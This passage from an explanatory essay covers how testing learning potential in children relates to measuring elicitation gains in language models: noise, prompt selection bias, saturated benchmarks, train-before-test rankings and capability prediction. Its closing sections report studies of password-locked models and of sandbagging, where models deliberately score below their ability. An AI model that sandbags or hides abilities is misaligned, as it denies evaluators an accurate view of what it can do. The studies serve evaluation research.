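The study behind these statements used verbal scores from 494 people in California, first tested as young children in the 1920s and 1930s. McNeish and colleagues fitted the curves to scores up to age 20 and then predicted the held-out scores from ages 34 to 72. Capacity explained 43% of the variance in the adult scores, 2.7 times the 16% explained by ability estimated in the usual way. The corresponding correlations are about .66 and .40, a ratio of 1.6.

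The improvement is still large, and predicting scores that weren't used to fit the curves is a fair test. The baseline was also stronger than the publicity suggests. It was an ability estimate from a model for repeated tests, so the comparison wasn't simply between many tests and one. A further comparison would be with a plain regression that uses all the childhood scores and estimates their weights from the data, as Cronbach and Furby recommend. If that regression also explained about 40% of the variance, the advantage would come from using the whole record, not from the idea of capacity.

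Capacity also differs from the potential that other learning-potential testers look for, because nobody gives standardised help between the tests. The curve therefore reflects whatever teaching each person happened to get. ASU News quotes McNeish as saying that the scores predict where people will end up if they stay on the same trajectory. Dumas and McNeish report that capacity depends less on race, gender and poverty than ordinary scores do. But for a child like Olivia, whose teaching has never suited her, a curve through her past scores forecasts how she will do if her teaching stays the same.

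## Measurement error in the elicitation gains of language models

A language model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the tester may have asked in a way that didn't bring it out. In elicitation, the tester tries to rule out the second explanation by rewriting the prompt, giving the model tools such as a code interpreter, letting it try several times, or fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of the task).

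Measuring elicitation in a language model has the same parts as a dynamic test. The default score, which the model gets with an ordinary prompt alone, corresponds to the pretest score. Elicitation corresponds to the help, and the elicited score to the posttest score. The elicitation gain is the elicited score minus the default score.

### One model's gain, and differences between models

A tester needs a standard error to judge whether one model's gain is real, and the reliability of the gain scores to judge whether some models gain more than others.

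Suppose a model answers 500 questions, and a better prompt raises its score from 60% to 66%:

| | Right with the better prompt | Wrong with the better prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right by default | 279 | 21 |
| Wrong by default | 51 | 149 |

A tester who has only the two percentages must treat the runs as independent. The standard error of the gain is then √(.60 × .40/500 + .66 × .34/500), or 3.0 points. The gain is 2.0 standard errors, which is barely significant.

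But the model answered the same questions both times, and its scores on them correlate at about .7 between runs. Subtracting the scores question by question removes the differences in difficulty that both runs share. This lowers the standard error to 1.7 points, so the same gain is now 3.6 standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis wherever possible because it makes comparisons more precise without more data.

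This is consistent with the puzzle test, where a high correlation between pretest and posttest made gains unreliable. That correlation was across children, and a high one meant that their true gains hardly differed. The correlation here is across questions, within one model.

A correlation of .7 is rather high if the model answers each question once. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as that of a single score. This implies a correlation of about .5, which would make the gain in the example 2.8 standard errors. One model's answers under two prompts may correlate more highly than the answers of two different models, but a tester should calculate the correlation rather than assume it.

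Comparing models is harder. Suppose five models have true gains with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each gain has a standard error of 1.7. The reliability of the gains is then about .6, and the observed gains will have a standard deviation of about 2.6. But with only five models, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from 1.6 to 7.5. Error alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.7, which falls within this interval, so the results would fit equally well whether the models all gain the same amount or differ greatly. With thirty models the interval would be 2.1 to 3.5, which rules out error as the only explanation.

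Testers rarely have thirty models, and the models they have are often closely related. Wang found that models with similar overall scores tend to get the same questions right, probably because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. If such models also respond similarly to a better prompt, their true gains differ little and the reliability of the gain scores is low, even when each model clearly improved.

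### Which questions, and which run

A model's score contains error from two sources. One is the choice of questions, since another 500 of the same kind could give a different score. The other is randomness in how answers are generated, because of which the model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next.

The two error variances add up. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success varies evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. One-third of the error variance then comes from the choice of questions and two-thirds from the run. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the second part:

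| Answers per question | Error variance, compared with one answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 44% |
| Unlimited | 33% |

Wang measured both parts on real tests and found that variation between runs is usually the larger part in paired comparisons, so averaging over runs helps a good deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant without pairing or averaging. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

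In the 500-question example, suppose that two-thirds of the paired error variance comes from variation between runs. Ten answers per question with each prompt would cut the standard error from 1.7 points to 1.1, but no number of answers could bring it below 1.0. To reduce it further, the tester needs more questions. By Miller's calculation, detecting a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time requires nearly 1,000 questions under plausible assumptions, even with no variation between runs.

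If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, its average over ten attempts will be about 20%, but it will succeed at least once in 89% of such sets of ten. Averaging estimates the same ability more precisely, while taking the best of ten is itself a form of elicitation and raises the score. A fair test of a new prompt therefore gives the old prompt as many attempts as the new one. The old prompt then serves the same purpose as an untrained retest group, and some gains disappear in this comparison. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports other researchers' finding that automatically refined software built around a model did not consistently beat the unrefined version given the same computing budget.

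Some testers try to remove the variation between runs by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Miller advises against this. At temperature zero, a model will always be right on a true-or-false question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always wrong on a question it used to get right 40% of the time. In his example, this triples the variance due to the choice of questions. The total variance is the same as for a single run at the normal temperature, but averaging over repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

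A gain also looks more certain than it is if related questions are treated as independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A prompt that helps a model understand one passage may help with every question about it, so the test provides much less independent evidence than 9,622 unrelated questions would. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error of one model's score tripled.

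### The best of ten prompts

Elicitation usually means trying many prompts and keeping the best one. Suppose a model's true score is 60% with each of ten prompts. On a test of 200 questions, each measured score has a standard error of 3.5 points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will appear to score about 65%. A tester who uses that figure will report a gain of about 5 points when the true gain is zero. On new questions, the same prompt will score about 60%, just as children with extreme scores regress to the mean when retested.

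The best prompt's score is inflated less when all ten prompts are tested on the same questions, because an easy set raises every score and doesn't change which is highest. If half of each score's error variance is shared, the best prompt's score will be 3.8 points too high. Hu and Tang found that between 40% and 56% of the error variance in measured gains was shared when models rewrote a single instruction several times.

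Usually some prompts really are better than others. Hu and Tang give a formula for this case:

overstatement of the best prompt = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

σ is the standard deviation of the prompts' measured scores around their average, leaving out the shared error. h² is a reliability, the share of that variance due to true differences. The last term, κ, depends only on how many prompts the tester tried, and is 1.03 for four prompts and 1.54 for ten. If the true scores of the ten prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points, then h² is .4 and σ is 3.2. The best prompt will appear 4.9 points better than the average prompt, of which 1.9 points are real and 2.9 are luck.

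Luck can mislead a tester who tries only one new prompt and keeps it if it scores higher. Suppose the new prompt is truly 2 points worse than the old one and the standard error of the difference is 2 points. The new prompt will still score higher about one time in six, and in those cases it will appear about 1 point better on average.

Hu and Tang measured these errors in practice by scoring the chosen prompts on 600 questions that had played no part in the choice. One of the programs they tested, GEPA, has a model study its own failures and rewrite its instructions, and then keeps the version that scores best. When it chose on the basis of 16 questions, the gains in percentage points were:

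| Task | Gain on the 16 questions | Gain on 600 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting bank customers' messages | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics problems | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 questions for choosing, the two figures differed by at most 3 points. The experiments used simple tasks and small models, with at most 27 billion parameters. But the error comes from choosing based on noisy scores, so it would affect any model.

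The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. The second set keeps luck in choosing the prompt out of the reported score, but only if the tester doesn't revise the prompt after seeing the result. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this purpose differs from the usual one in machine learning. Choosing a prompt doesn't train the model, so the model can't memorise the questions.

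The second set of questions also has to be large. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instructions on 64 fresh questions. This removed the average bias, but a single estimate of the gain was still typically off by about 6 points. To measure gains of a few points, they would have needed a few hundred questions.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven models on law and mathematics questions. On average, the winning prompt's own score was between 1 and 3 points above their reference value. This gap probably overstates the error, because the reference gives nearly equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist, so part of the gap is the winner's real advantage. They also repeatedly chose a prompt on half the questions and scored it on the other half. Compared with those scores, the winner's own score was 0.7 to 0.9 points too high.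 An error of this size matters little for a gain of 10 points but could account for most of a gain of 1.

### Full marks and faulty tests

New questions don't help if they can't measure a gain. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems reported in real software projects. The model changes the code to fix each problem, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned.

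That is about 82 faulty problems. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so a much better prompt or model could have added only about 3 points.

Leaked answers have the opposite effect. The problems and their solutions are public, and every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of them from its training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. To test how much the models had memorised, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, varying its prompts over up to fifteen turns, and recovered some of the original fixes almost word for word. The elicitation succeeded, but it brought out memorised answers rather than programming skill. If a prompt used on the benchmark itself happened to do the same, it would produce a gain that would disappear on new problems.

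OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, although the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken tasks were all impossible, no model could have scored above about 70%, so the best model must have passed some of them. Some tasks have tests that check too little to catch incomplete fixes. Broken tasks can therefore make a gain look too small or too large, and we can't tell which from the total score.

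A fix may also pass the tests without being what a user wants. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review the models' fixes. They would have rejected many that passed the tests. A prompt that raises the pass rate may therefore raise the rate of acceptable fixes by less.

Other tests have become too easy. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. On one group of hacking challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94%, so a better prompt or a better model could have added at most 6 points.

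Even tests built to be very hard can reach this point quickly. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) designed without any deliberate way to break in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute's tests of three models on this network with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. Better elicitation can't raise that score, but twelve successes don't prove that the model never fails. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would pass all twelve runs more than one time in four. To see any further gain, testers need a harder network or another measure, such as how long the attack takes.

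### Training compute as a common unit

Even between the floor and the ceiling, a percentage point doesn't always represent the same amount of ability. A tester who wants to know whether a search tool helps more with general knowledge than a calculator does with arithmetic also has to compare points on two different tests.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve a model's score as much as the elicitation did. They estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase.

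Converting a gain in points to a multiple of training computation requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of computation. Suppose that in such a series, ten times the computation raises the score from 60% to 72%. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, the 6-point gain in the example is equivalent to multiplying computation by √10, or about 3.2. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, 2.7 to 9.3 points, corresponds to factors of 1.7 to 5.9.

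This is easier to interpret than 6 points, because it compares a better prompt with something developers pay for. But the new unit doesn't remove the ceiling. Near the top of the scale, ten times the computation might add only 2 points, so a 1-point measurement error would change the result by a factor of about 3. The result also depends on which models are in the series. Some help, such as a search tool that finds this morning's news, has no equivalent in any amount of training.

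### Testing a model again from the same state

Models are much easier to test repeatedly than people, because a tester can restore a model to exactly the state it was in before the first question. The model can take the pretest a hundred times without benefiting from practice, and the tester can even give the posttest first. Dora, the invented patient, could not unlearn the card-sorting rules between her first session and her second. Wang observes that this kind of error usually can't be measured directly in people, because they don't completely forget their earlier thoughts.

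A tester can therefore make the error from variation between runs as small as the budget allows, and can reduce the error from the choice of questions by writing more of them. This can make the gain very precise for a single model, even when a single child's gain would be too imprecise to be useful.

Restoring the model to its starting state removes practice only if the practice took place during the test. If a developer trained the model on the benchmark's questions, that practice is already part of the starting state. An agent that keeps notes between tasks also carries over information from earlier tasks unless the tester deletes the notes.

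### Why a small gain is not an upper limit

A precise measurement doesn't rule out the other explanation for a low score. Suppose a tester tries a new prompt on 10,000 questions and measures a gain of 0.5 points, give or take 0.3. The prompt did very little, but much ability may still be hidden, because another prompt, a better tool or a short period of fine-tuning might have done much more. Likewise, if Ana's lesson had been useless, her gain wouldn't have shown how much she could learn.

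Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that in February 2026 Epoch upgraded the software through which models worked on the problems, the computing environments, and the limits on how much text a model could process. When Epoch retested key models, their performance improved significantly. The earlier scores had understated what those models could do, and averaging over more runs with the old software would have made the scores more precise without correcting that error.

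In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same default score. They propose a way to measure how much of an improvement fine-tuning had to teach. The researcher trains the model on one example at a time and, before each one, records how badly the model predicts the right answer. The researcher adds up these losses, measured in bits, and subtracts from the total the loss that the fully trained model would have on the same number of new examples. The difference is the information that the model absorbed from the training.

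Two hypothetical models both start by guessing among four answers, a loss of 2 bits per question, and end at a loss of 0.2 bits. The first improves steadily over 10 examples and then stops improving, and the second does the same over 1,000. While improving, each model is on average 0.9 bits above its final loss, so the first absorbs about 9 bits and the second about 900. Their gains are identical, but the first model probably had most of the ability already. It might also have learned only how to format its answers, which Donoway and colleagues treat separately from learning a capability. The method also works only when the training succeeds, because if fine-tuning fails to improve the score, the ability may be missing or the training may have been poor.

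An upper limit would be a claim about every prompt, tool and training method that anyone might try. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove that a random sample of tasks is enough to estimate a system's average performance, but in general can't establish that the system is correct on every task, because all the errors may lie in a few untested cases. The same reasoning applies to prompts. If one prompt in a million brings out a dangerous ability, a tester who tries 1,000 at random has about one chance in 1,000 of finding it. Skilled testers and attackers don't search at random, but nobody can say how much better than random either group does.

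A large gain that holds up on fresh questions proves that the model can reach the higher score, but a small gain proves only that one kind of help failed. Evaluators can make this limit clear by describing the help they gave. Epoch AI publishes its tools, its token limits and a dated list of changes, so a reader can tell whether two scores came from the same set-up. AISI warns that its results with safeguards off don't reflect how the models perform in public use. Irregular limits its claim to the capabilities it observed in GPT-6 Astra, which it reports did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The same model broke into Zero Energy, which had been through a security design review. The targets may not have been equally hard, but anyone who had read Irregular's result as a limit on the model would have had to revise that reading.

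## Whether a model's score after equal training predicts its other results

Developers know which tests their models will face, and many train with those tests in mind. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. The term covers methods that don't use leaked answers, such as adding question-and-answer exercises to the training data or choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it leaves models unequally prepared for a test. Colvin's condition for trusting a static test, that everyone has had the same opportunity to learn its content, then fails for models too.

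They tested 56 base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention practices of this kind. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this training, the newer models led by only half a point on both tests.

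Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, they fine-tuned some of the older models on the task, which gave those models leads of 9 and 22 points over the rest, much like the leads of the newer models. Further training for both groups removed these leads too. In the second, they used two tests on which newer models had no significant advantage. These tests normally score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the researchers instead listed the answers and had the model choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Much of the newer models' apparent advantage in knowledge was therefore skill at multiple-choice questions.

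The extra training also changed how the developers' models compared. Before it, Qwen 1.5 models beat Llama 2 and Pythia models that had used as much computation, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, the three families followed nearly the same curve. Qwen's earlier lead mattered to anyone using the models as released, but was a poor guide for anyone planning to train them further.

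### Sixty-one models and twenty-four benchmarks

If unequal preparation distorts scores, it should make benchmarks disagree about which models are best, because a model may be prepared for one test and not for another. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) checked whether equal training makes benchmarks agree. They tested 61 models from six families, each with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size). The 24 benchmarks covered language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine, mostly with multiple-choice questions.

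For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on up to 50,000 training examples, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models in all. They tried three learning rates, which control how much each example changes the model, and went through the data five times. They chose the version that scored best on one set of questions, then scored it on another set.

They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau. To calculate it, take every possible pair of models and check whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

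tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. Five of the six pairs are in the same order on both benchmarks and one pair, A and B, is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = .67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2.

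| | Default scores | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks, average tau | .52 | .76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | .55 | .84 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) with the other benchmarks | .23 | .74 |

On average, two benchmarks ordered 76% of model pairs the same way before the training and 88% after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Average agreement still rose, from .58 to .77, when Zhang and colleagues treated models as tied unless their scores differed significantly, so chance differences between close models don't explain the increase.

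Putting five solved examples in the prompt, with no training, produced part of the increase, raising the average from .52 to .61. The .76 may be a little high, because Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models had failed to improve with fine-tuning. Dropping them was reasonable, but the figure therefore covers only benchmarks on which the training usually worked.

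### How much of the agreement is size

The models ranged from 70 million parameters to 14 billion, and bigger models usually do better at everything. Someone choosing a model often has a limit on size and wants the best one within it. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within groups of similar size, each with at least five models:

| Size (billions of parameters) | Average tau, default scores | Average tau after equal training |
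|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | .38 | .65 |
| 1 to 2 | .53 | .56 |
| 2 to 3 | .45 | .70 |
| 6 to 7 | .34 | .42 |
| 7 to 8 | .19 | .28 |
| 9 to 10 | .15 | .43 |
| All 61 models | .52 | .76 |

Training raised agreement between benchmarks in every group, but agreement often remained weak. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks put only 64% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this disagreement is measurement error, which matters more when models are close in ability. The Pythia and Yi families fit this pattern. Agreement rose from .25 to .88 among the eight Pythia models, which differ mainly in size, but only from .25 to .30 among the Yi models, which had all used similar amounts of computation.

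Model size also complicates the finding that one factor dominates the scores. Zhang and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 24 scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. This sum accounted for 70% of the variance in default scores and 86% after training. Among the Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74% to 93%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's potential is largely a single factor, and that the other factors in default scores may reflect exposure to particular tasks.

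But the main factor in the models' scores rises with the computation used to train them, much as children's test scores rise with age. If children aged 4 to 14 took tests of vocabulary, drawing and running, one factor would dominate their scores because older children do better on all three, and it would be a mistake to call that factor the children's potential.

Two studies that did not equalise training support this caution. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two experiments in which standard methods found a dominant factor that tracked model size. A method that let several capabilities grow with size, each along its own curve, fitted the scores better and predicted new ones better. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, which seemed to correspond to comprehension, reasoning and language modelling.

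### Perplexity before and after training

Zhang and colleagues also compared the benchmarks with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better). They used encyclopedia articles, technical questions and summaries of scientific papers from 2025, all newer than the models. Before extra training, rankings by perplexity agreed only moderately with rankings on the benchmarks (average tau .48). After the models had trained on each kind of material, the average tau rose to .74.

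The more revealing comparison is between perplexity before fine-tuning and benchmark scores after it, where the average tau for base models was .78. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning brings out something the models already had, rather than creating the agreement. The argument is fair because a score taken before fine-tuning can't depend on how well a model responds to fine-tuning.

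It also counts against the method. Results on two benchmarks, both measured after fine-tuning, agreed at .76, so a static measure predicted the trained results about as well as another trained result did. These figures give no sign that comparing base models of different sizes requires the training, though the two averages cover somewhat different models, partly because the researchers' software measured perplexity wrongly for the Gemma family.

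For instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, the agreement was only .51. This training tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. So perplexity predicts benchmark scores best when developers have changed the models little since their original training.

### A posttest that is not a gain

Train-before-test ranks models by the score they reach after training, however much or little they improved. Here are three invented models:

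| | Default score | Score after equal training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, well prepared | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| Model B, unprepared | 35 | 66 | 31 |
| Model C, unprepared | 30 | 55 | 25 |

A's default score is far higher than B's, although the two are equally good once both have prepared. C gains far more than A but still ends up 11 points behind it. Only the posttest gives the order that matters to someone who intends to train the model anyway. In the real data, too, a large gain mostly showed that a model had been poorly prepared before fine-tuning. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, often starting at chance level and improving by more than 10 points.

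*No Second Run* (2026), a report on building a model called 801-30B-A3B, uses both a gain score and a posttest score to judge the model during its original training. The gain score, called "learning aptitude", is the score gained for each tenfold increase in fine-tuning data. The posttest score is the highest the model reaches under several ways of adapting and testing it. A version of the model that had already learned most of what the fine-tuning teaches would have low learning aptitude, even if it was the best version to keep, so the team was right not to rely on that measure alone.

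In people, too, posttest scores were more stable on retesting than gain scores and predicted everyday functioning better. The main problem with gains in people is measurement error, whereas a model's gain mostly measures how much preparation the model lacked, even when the error is small.

Equal training also offsets earlier differences in training much more fully in models than in children. A 45-minute lesson can't make up for years of unequal schooling, so a child's posttest still reflects that schooling. Fine-tuning on many thousands of examples removed nearly all of the newer models' lead. But the patients' posttest predicted an outcome outside the test, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared benchmarks with one another. They also didn't examine how well gains predict, so their results can't show that posttests predict better than gains.

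### Equal training without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training questions, so testers have to find some elsewhere, and their choice can affect the score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its score on the test MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection, so "equal training" is equal only with respect to the training data chosen.

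They propose reinforcement learning instead, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. In the first stage, the model practises on a single question whose answer the tester supplies, which mostly teaches it the format. In the second stage, it answers each of the benchmark's own questions 32 times without seeing the correct answers, and training rewards the most common answer to each question.

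Training on the test questions could inflate scores, so Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same. Changing the single example used in the first stage moved the score by less than a point. On one benchmark, the method took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on a large collection.

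The correlation between models' scores on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, rose from .58 to .91. Wang and Heckel then compared base models with versions that other researchers had trained for reasoning. In published results, these versions beat one 7-billion-parameter base model by an average of 27 points. The gap almost disappeared after all the models received the same reinforcement learning. One exception, a version trained on answers from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead.

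In a smaller comparison on MATH500, a Llama base model went from 0.6% to 40.5%, while its specially trained version went from 50.0% to 46.3%. The gap narrowed mostly because the base model improved. The specially trained version's fall of nearly 4 points may not be real, because the first score in each pair comes from the original researchers, who may have tested the models differently.

These results are better evidence of latent capability than the earlier ones on GSM8K, where the 600,000 mathematics problems could have taught the older models some mathematics. Here, the tester supplies a correct answer only to the first question, and the rest of the reward depends on what the model already tends to say.

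That dependence is also the method's weakness. On a test of medical diagnosis, a small model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because its answers only had to match each other to earn the reward. With both stages, the smallest Gemma model improved from 21.9% to 42.3% on this test. Wang and Heckel say the method doesn't suit programming tasks, where agreement among answers is a poor sign of correctness.

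### Predicting the trained score without the training

Fine-tuning every candidate model is expensive, so developers would like to predict the results in advance. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, removed size as a clue by making 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed in their pre-training data and prediction task. They fine-tuned every version on three kinds of task: common-sense questions, answering questions with the help of retrieved documents, and answering from memory. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs, they checked which measurements taken before fine-tuning correctly predicted the version that did better after it.

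| Measurement before fine-tuning | Common sense | With documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing pieces of text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score with five solved examples, document task | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Trained combination of five measurements | 75% | 73% | 75% |

The first three rows cover all the pairs. The last is an average over pairs that played no part in building the combination.

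Ordinary perplexity's 33% is worse than chance and equivalent to a tau of about −.3, compared with .78 in Zhang and colleagues' study. The two findings can both be right. Across models of very different sizes, bigger ones have lower perplexity and also do better after training. Among models of the same size, any relationship between perplexity and results after training has to come from other differences. The way Zeng and colleagues made their versions may also have contributed to the reversal. They trained some to fill in missing text instead of continuing it, which puts those versions at a disadvantage on ordinary perplexity but may help with later fine-tuning.

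Even the best combination was wrong about a quarter of the time. It was right about 90% of the time when two versions differed a lot after fine-tuning, but close to chance when they differed little. That is still accurate enough to save money, because a developer would have had to fine-tune only the seven or eight versions that the combination ranked highest to be sure of including the best one.

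Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, used a criterion less like the benchmarks. They took base models with between 4 billion and a trillion parameters and measured how well the instruction-tuned versions wrote open-ended answers to medical questions. Scores on knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU correlated only weakly with the quality of those answers. The weak correlation is surprising because bigger models tend to do well on both.

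Their alternative tests whether the base model can recognise a good answer rather than write one. A strong model writes two answers of about the same length. One meets every requirement on a list, and the other breaks one, three or five of them. The score is how often the base model assigns the better answer a higher probability. On a set of complicated instructions, the score correlated .91 with the instruction-tuned models' results. It also correctly predicted that a 4-billion-parameter model would overtake a 7-billion-parameter one after reinforcement learning, though that is only one pair.

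The .91 correlation is impressive for a static test, but the test and the criteria are more alike than they seem. Li and colleagues built the answer pairs from the same benchmarks they used as criteria, with the same lists of requirements, so a base model that is sensitive to those requirements should do well on both. The developers had also trained the instruction-tuned models in their own ways, so part of the correlation may arise because developers with good base models are also good at later training.

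### From agreement to latent capability

An essay on benchmarks from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems poses a choice between a worse student who prepared more for the exam and a better student who prepared less. Train-before-test is a good way to find the better student if both will get to prepare. What "better" means for models is less clear, and calling it latent capability or potential goes beyond the results in several ways.

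Agreement between benchmarks does not show that scores predict how useful a model will be at work. Zhang and colleagues compared results on short, mostly multiple-choice questions after the same kind of fine-tuning, so a model that responds unusually well to that procedure would rise in all 24 rankings. They also used a technique that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, which they acknowledge may not adapt every model fully. A model held back by the technique would appear to have less potential. The perplexity result for base models makes it unlikely that such effects explain most of the agreement, but they could affect comparisons between models of similar size, where the agreement was weakest.

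The score may also add little to what a tester already knows. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the amount of training computation and whether a model came before or after November 2023 explained 94% of the variance in default MMLU scores. After equal training, it explained 99%, and the date no longer mattered. A tester who knew how much computation each model had used could have predicted nearly all the trained scores without training anything. When developers don't publish that figure, the trained score is a useful substitute. But a high trained score on MMLU would then be evidence that the developer had used a lot of computation, rather than evidence of a hidden ability.

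All the models were also ones that anyone can download and train, and those in the ranking study had at most 14 billion parameters. The strongest models are much larger, and some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune theirs. The rankings of small models on short questions may not carry over to large models that use tools and work on a task for hours.

Whether training uncovered an ability or taught it matters for safety. Donoway and colleagues point out that someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas an ability that has to be taught takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict. A score after 50,000 examples measures what the model can do after that much training, but not whether the training uncovered the ability or taught it. Users may train the model far less or far more than that, depending on how determined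 they are.

### Abilities that researchers have hidden

Researchers can't check a person's learning-potential score against their true potential, but they can come close with a model by hiding an ability in it and testing whether a method finds it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) did this with models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover a hidden ability without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a narrower field than the ability itself. Reinforcement learning, which requires only that someone can judge the answers, also worked often but was less reliable.

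Recovering a hidden ability is only half of a proper test, because the same training might have taught the ability to a model that never had it. A study also needs models without the ability, like the untrained groups in studies of people except that these models get the training too. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| | Default score | After training on 50 examples | After training on 50,000 examples |
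|---|---|---|---|
| Ability hidden | 20 | 68 | 72 |
| Ability absent | 20 | 24 | 70 |

Scores after 50 training examples clearly distinguish the models that already had the hidden ability from those that didn't, but scores after 50,000 barely do, because both groups then have it. A training set large enough to equalise preparation may therefore be too large to detect which models had the ability beforehand. Testers who want to make claims about latent ability should report scores for several amounts of training, including very small ones.

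An ability hidden on purpose may also be easier to find than one that a model fails to show for other reasons. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do worse on a test than they could. One team prepared a mix of sandbagging and normal models, and another tried to work out which were which. Training brought out the hidden performance, but the researchers warn that it may do so more easily in models locked with a password than in models that underperform because of goals they developed themselves. The study had only ten models and one team of investigators, and the sandbagging models all came from the same base model. Even a method that succeeded on all ten could have a true success rate of about 70%. Some other promising techniques succeeded only after the game, when the investigators already knew which models were sandbagging.

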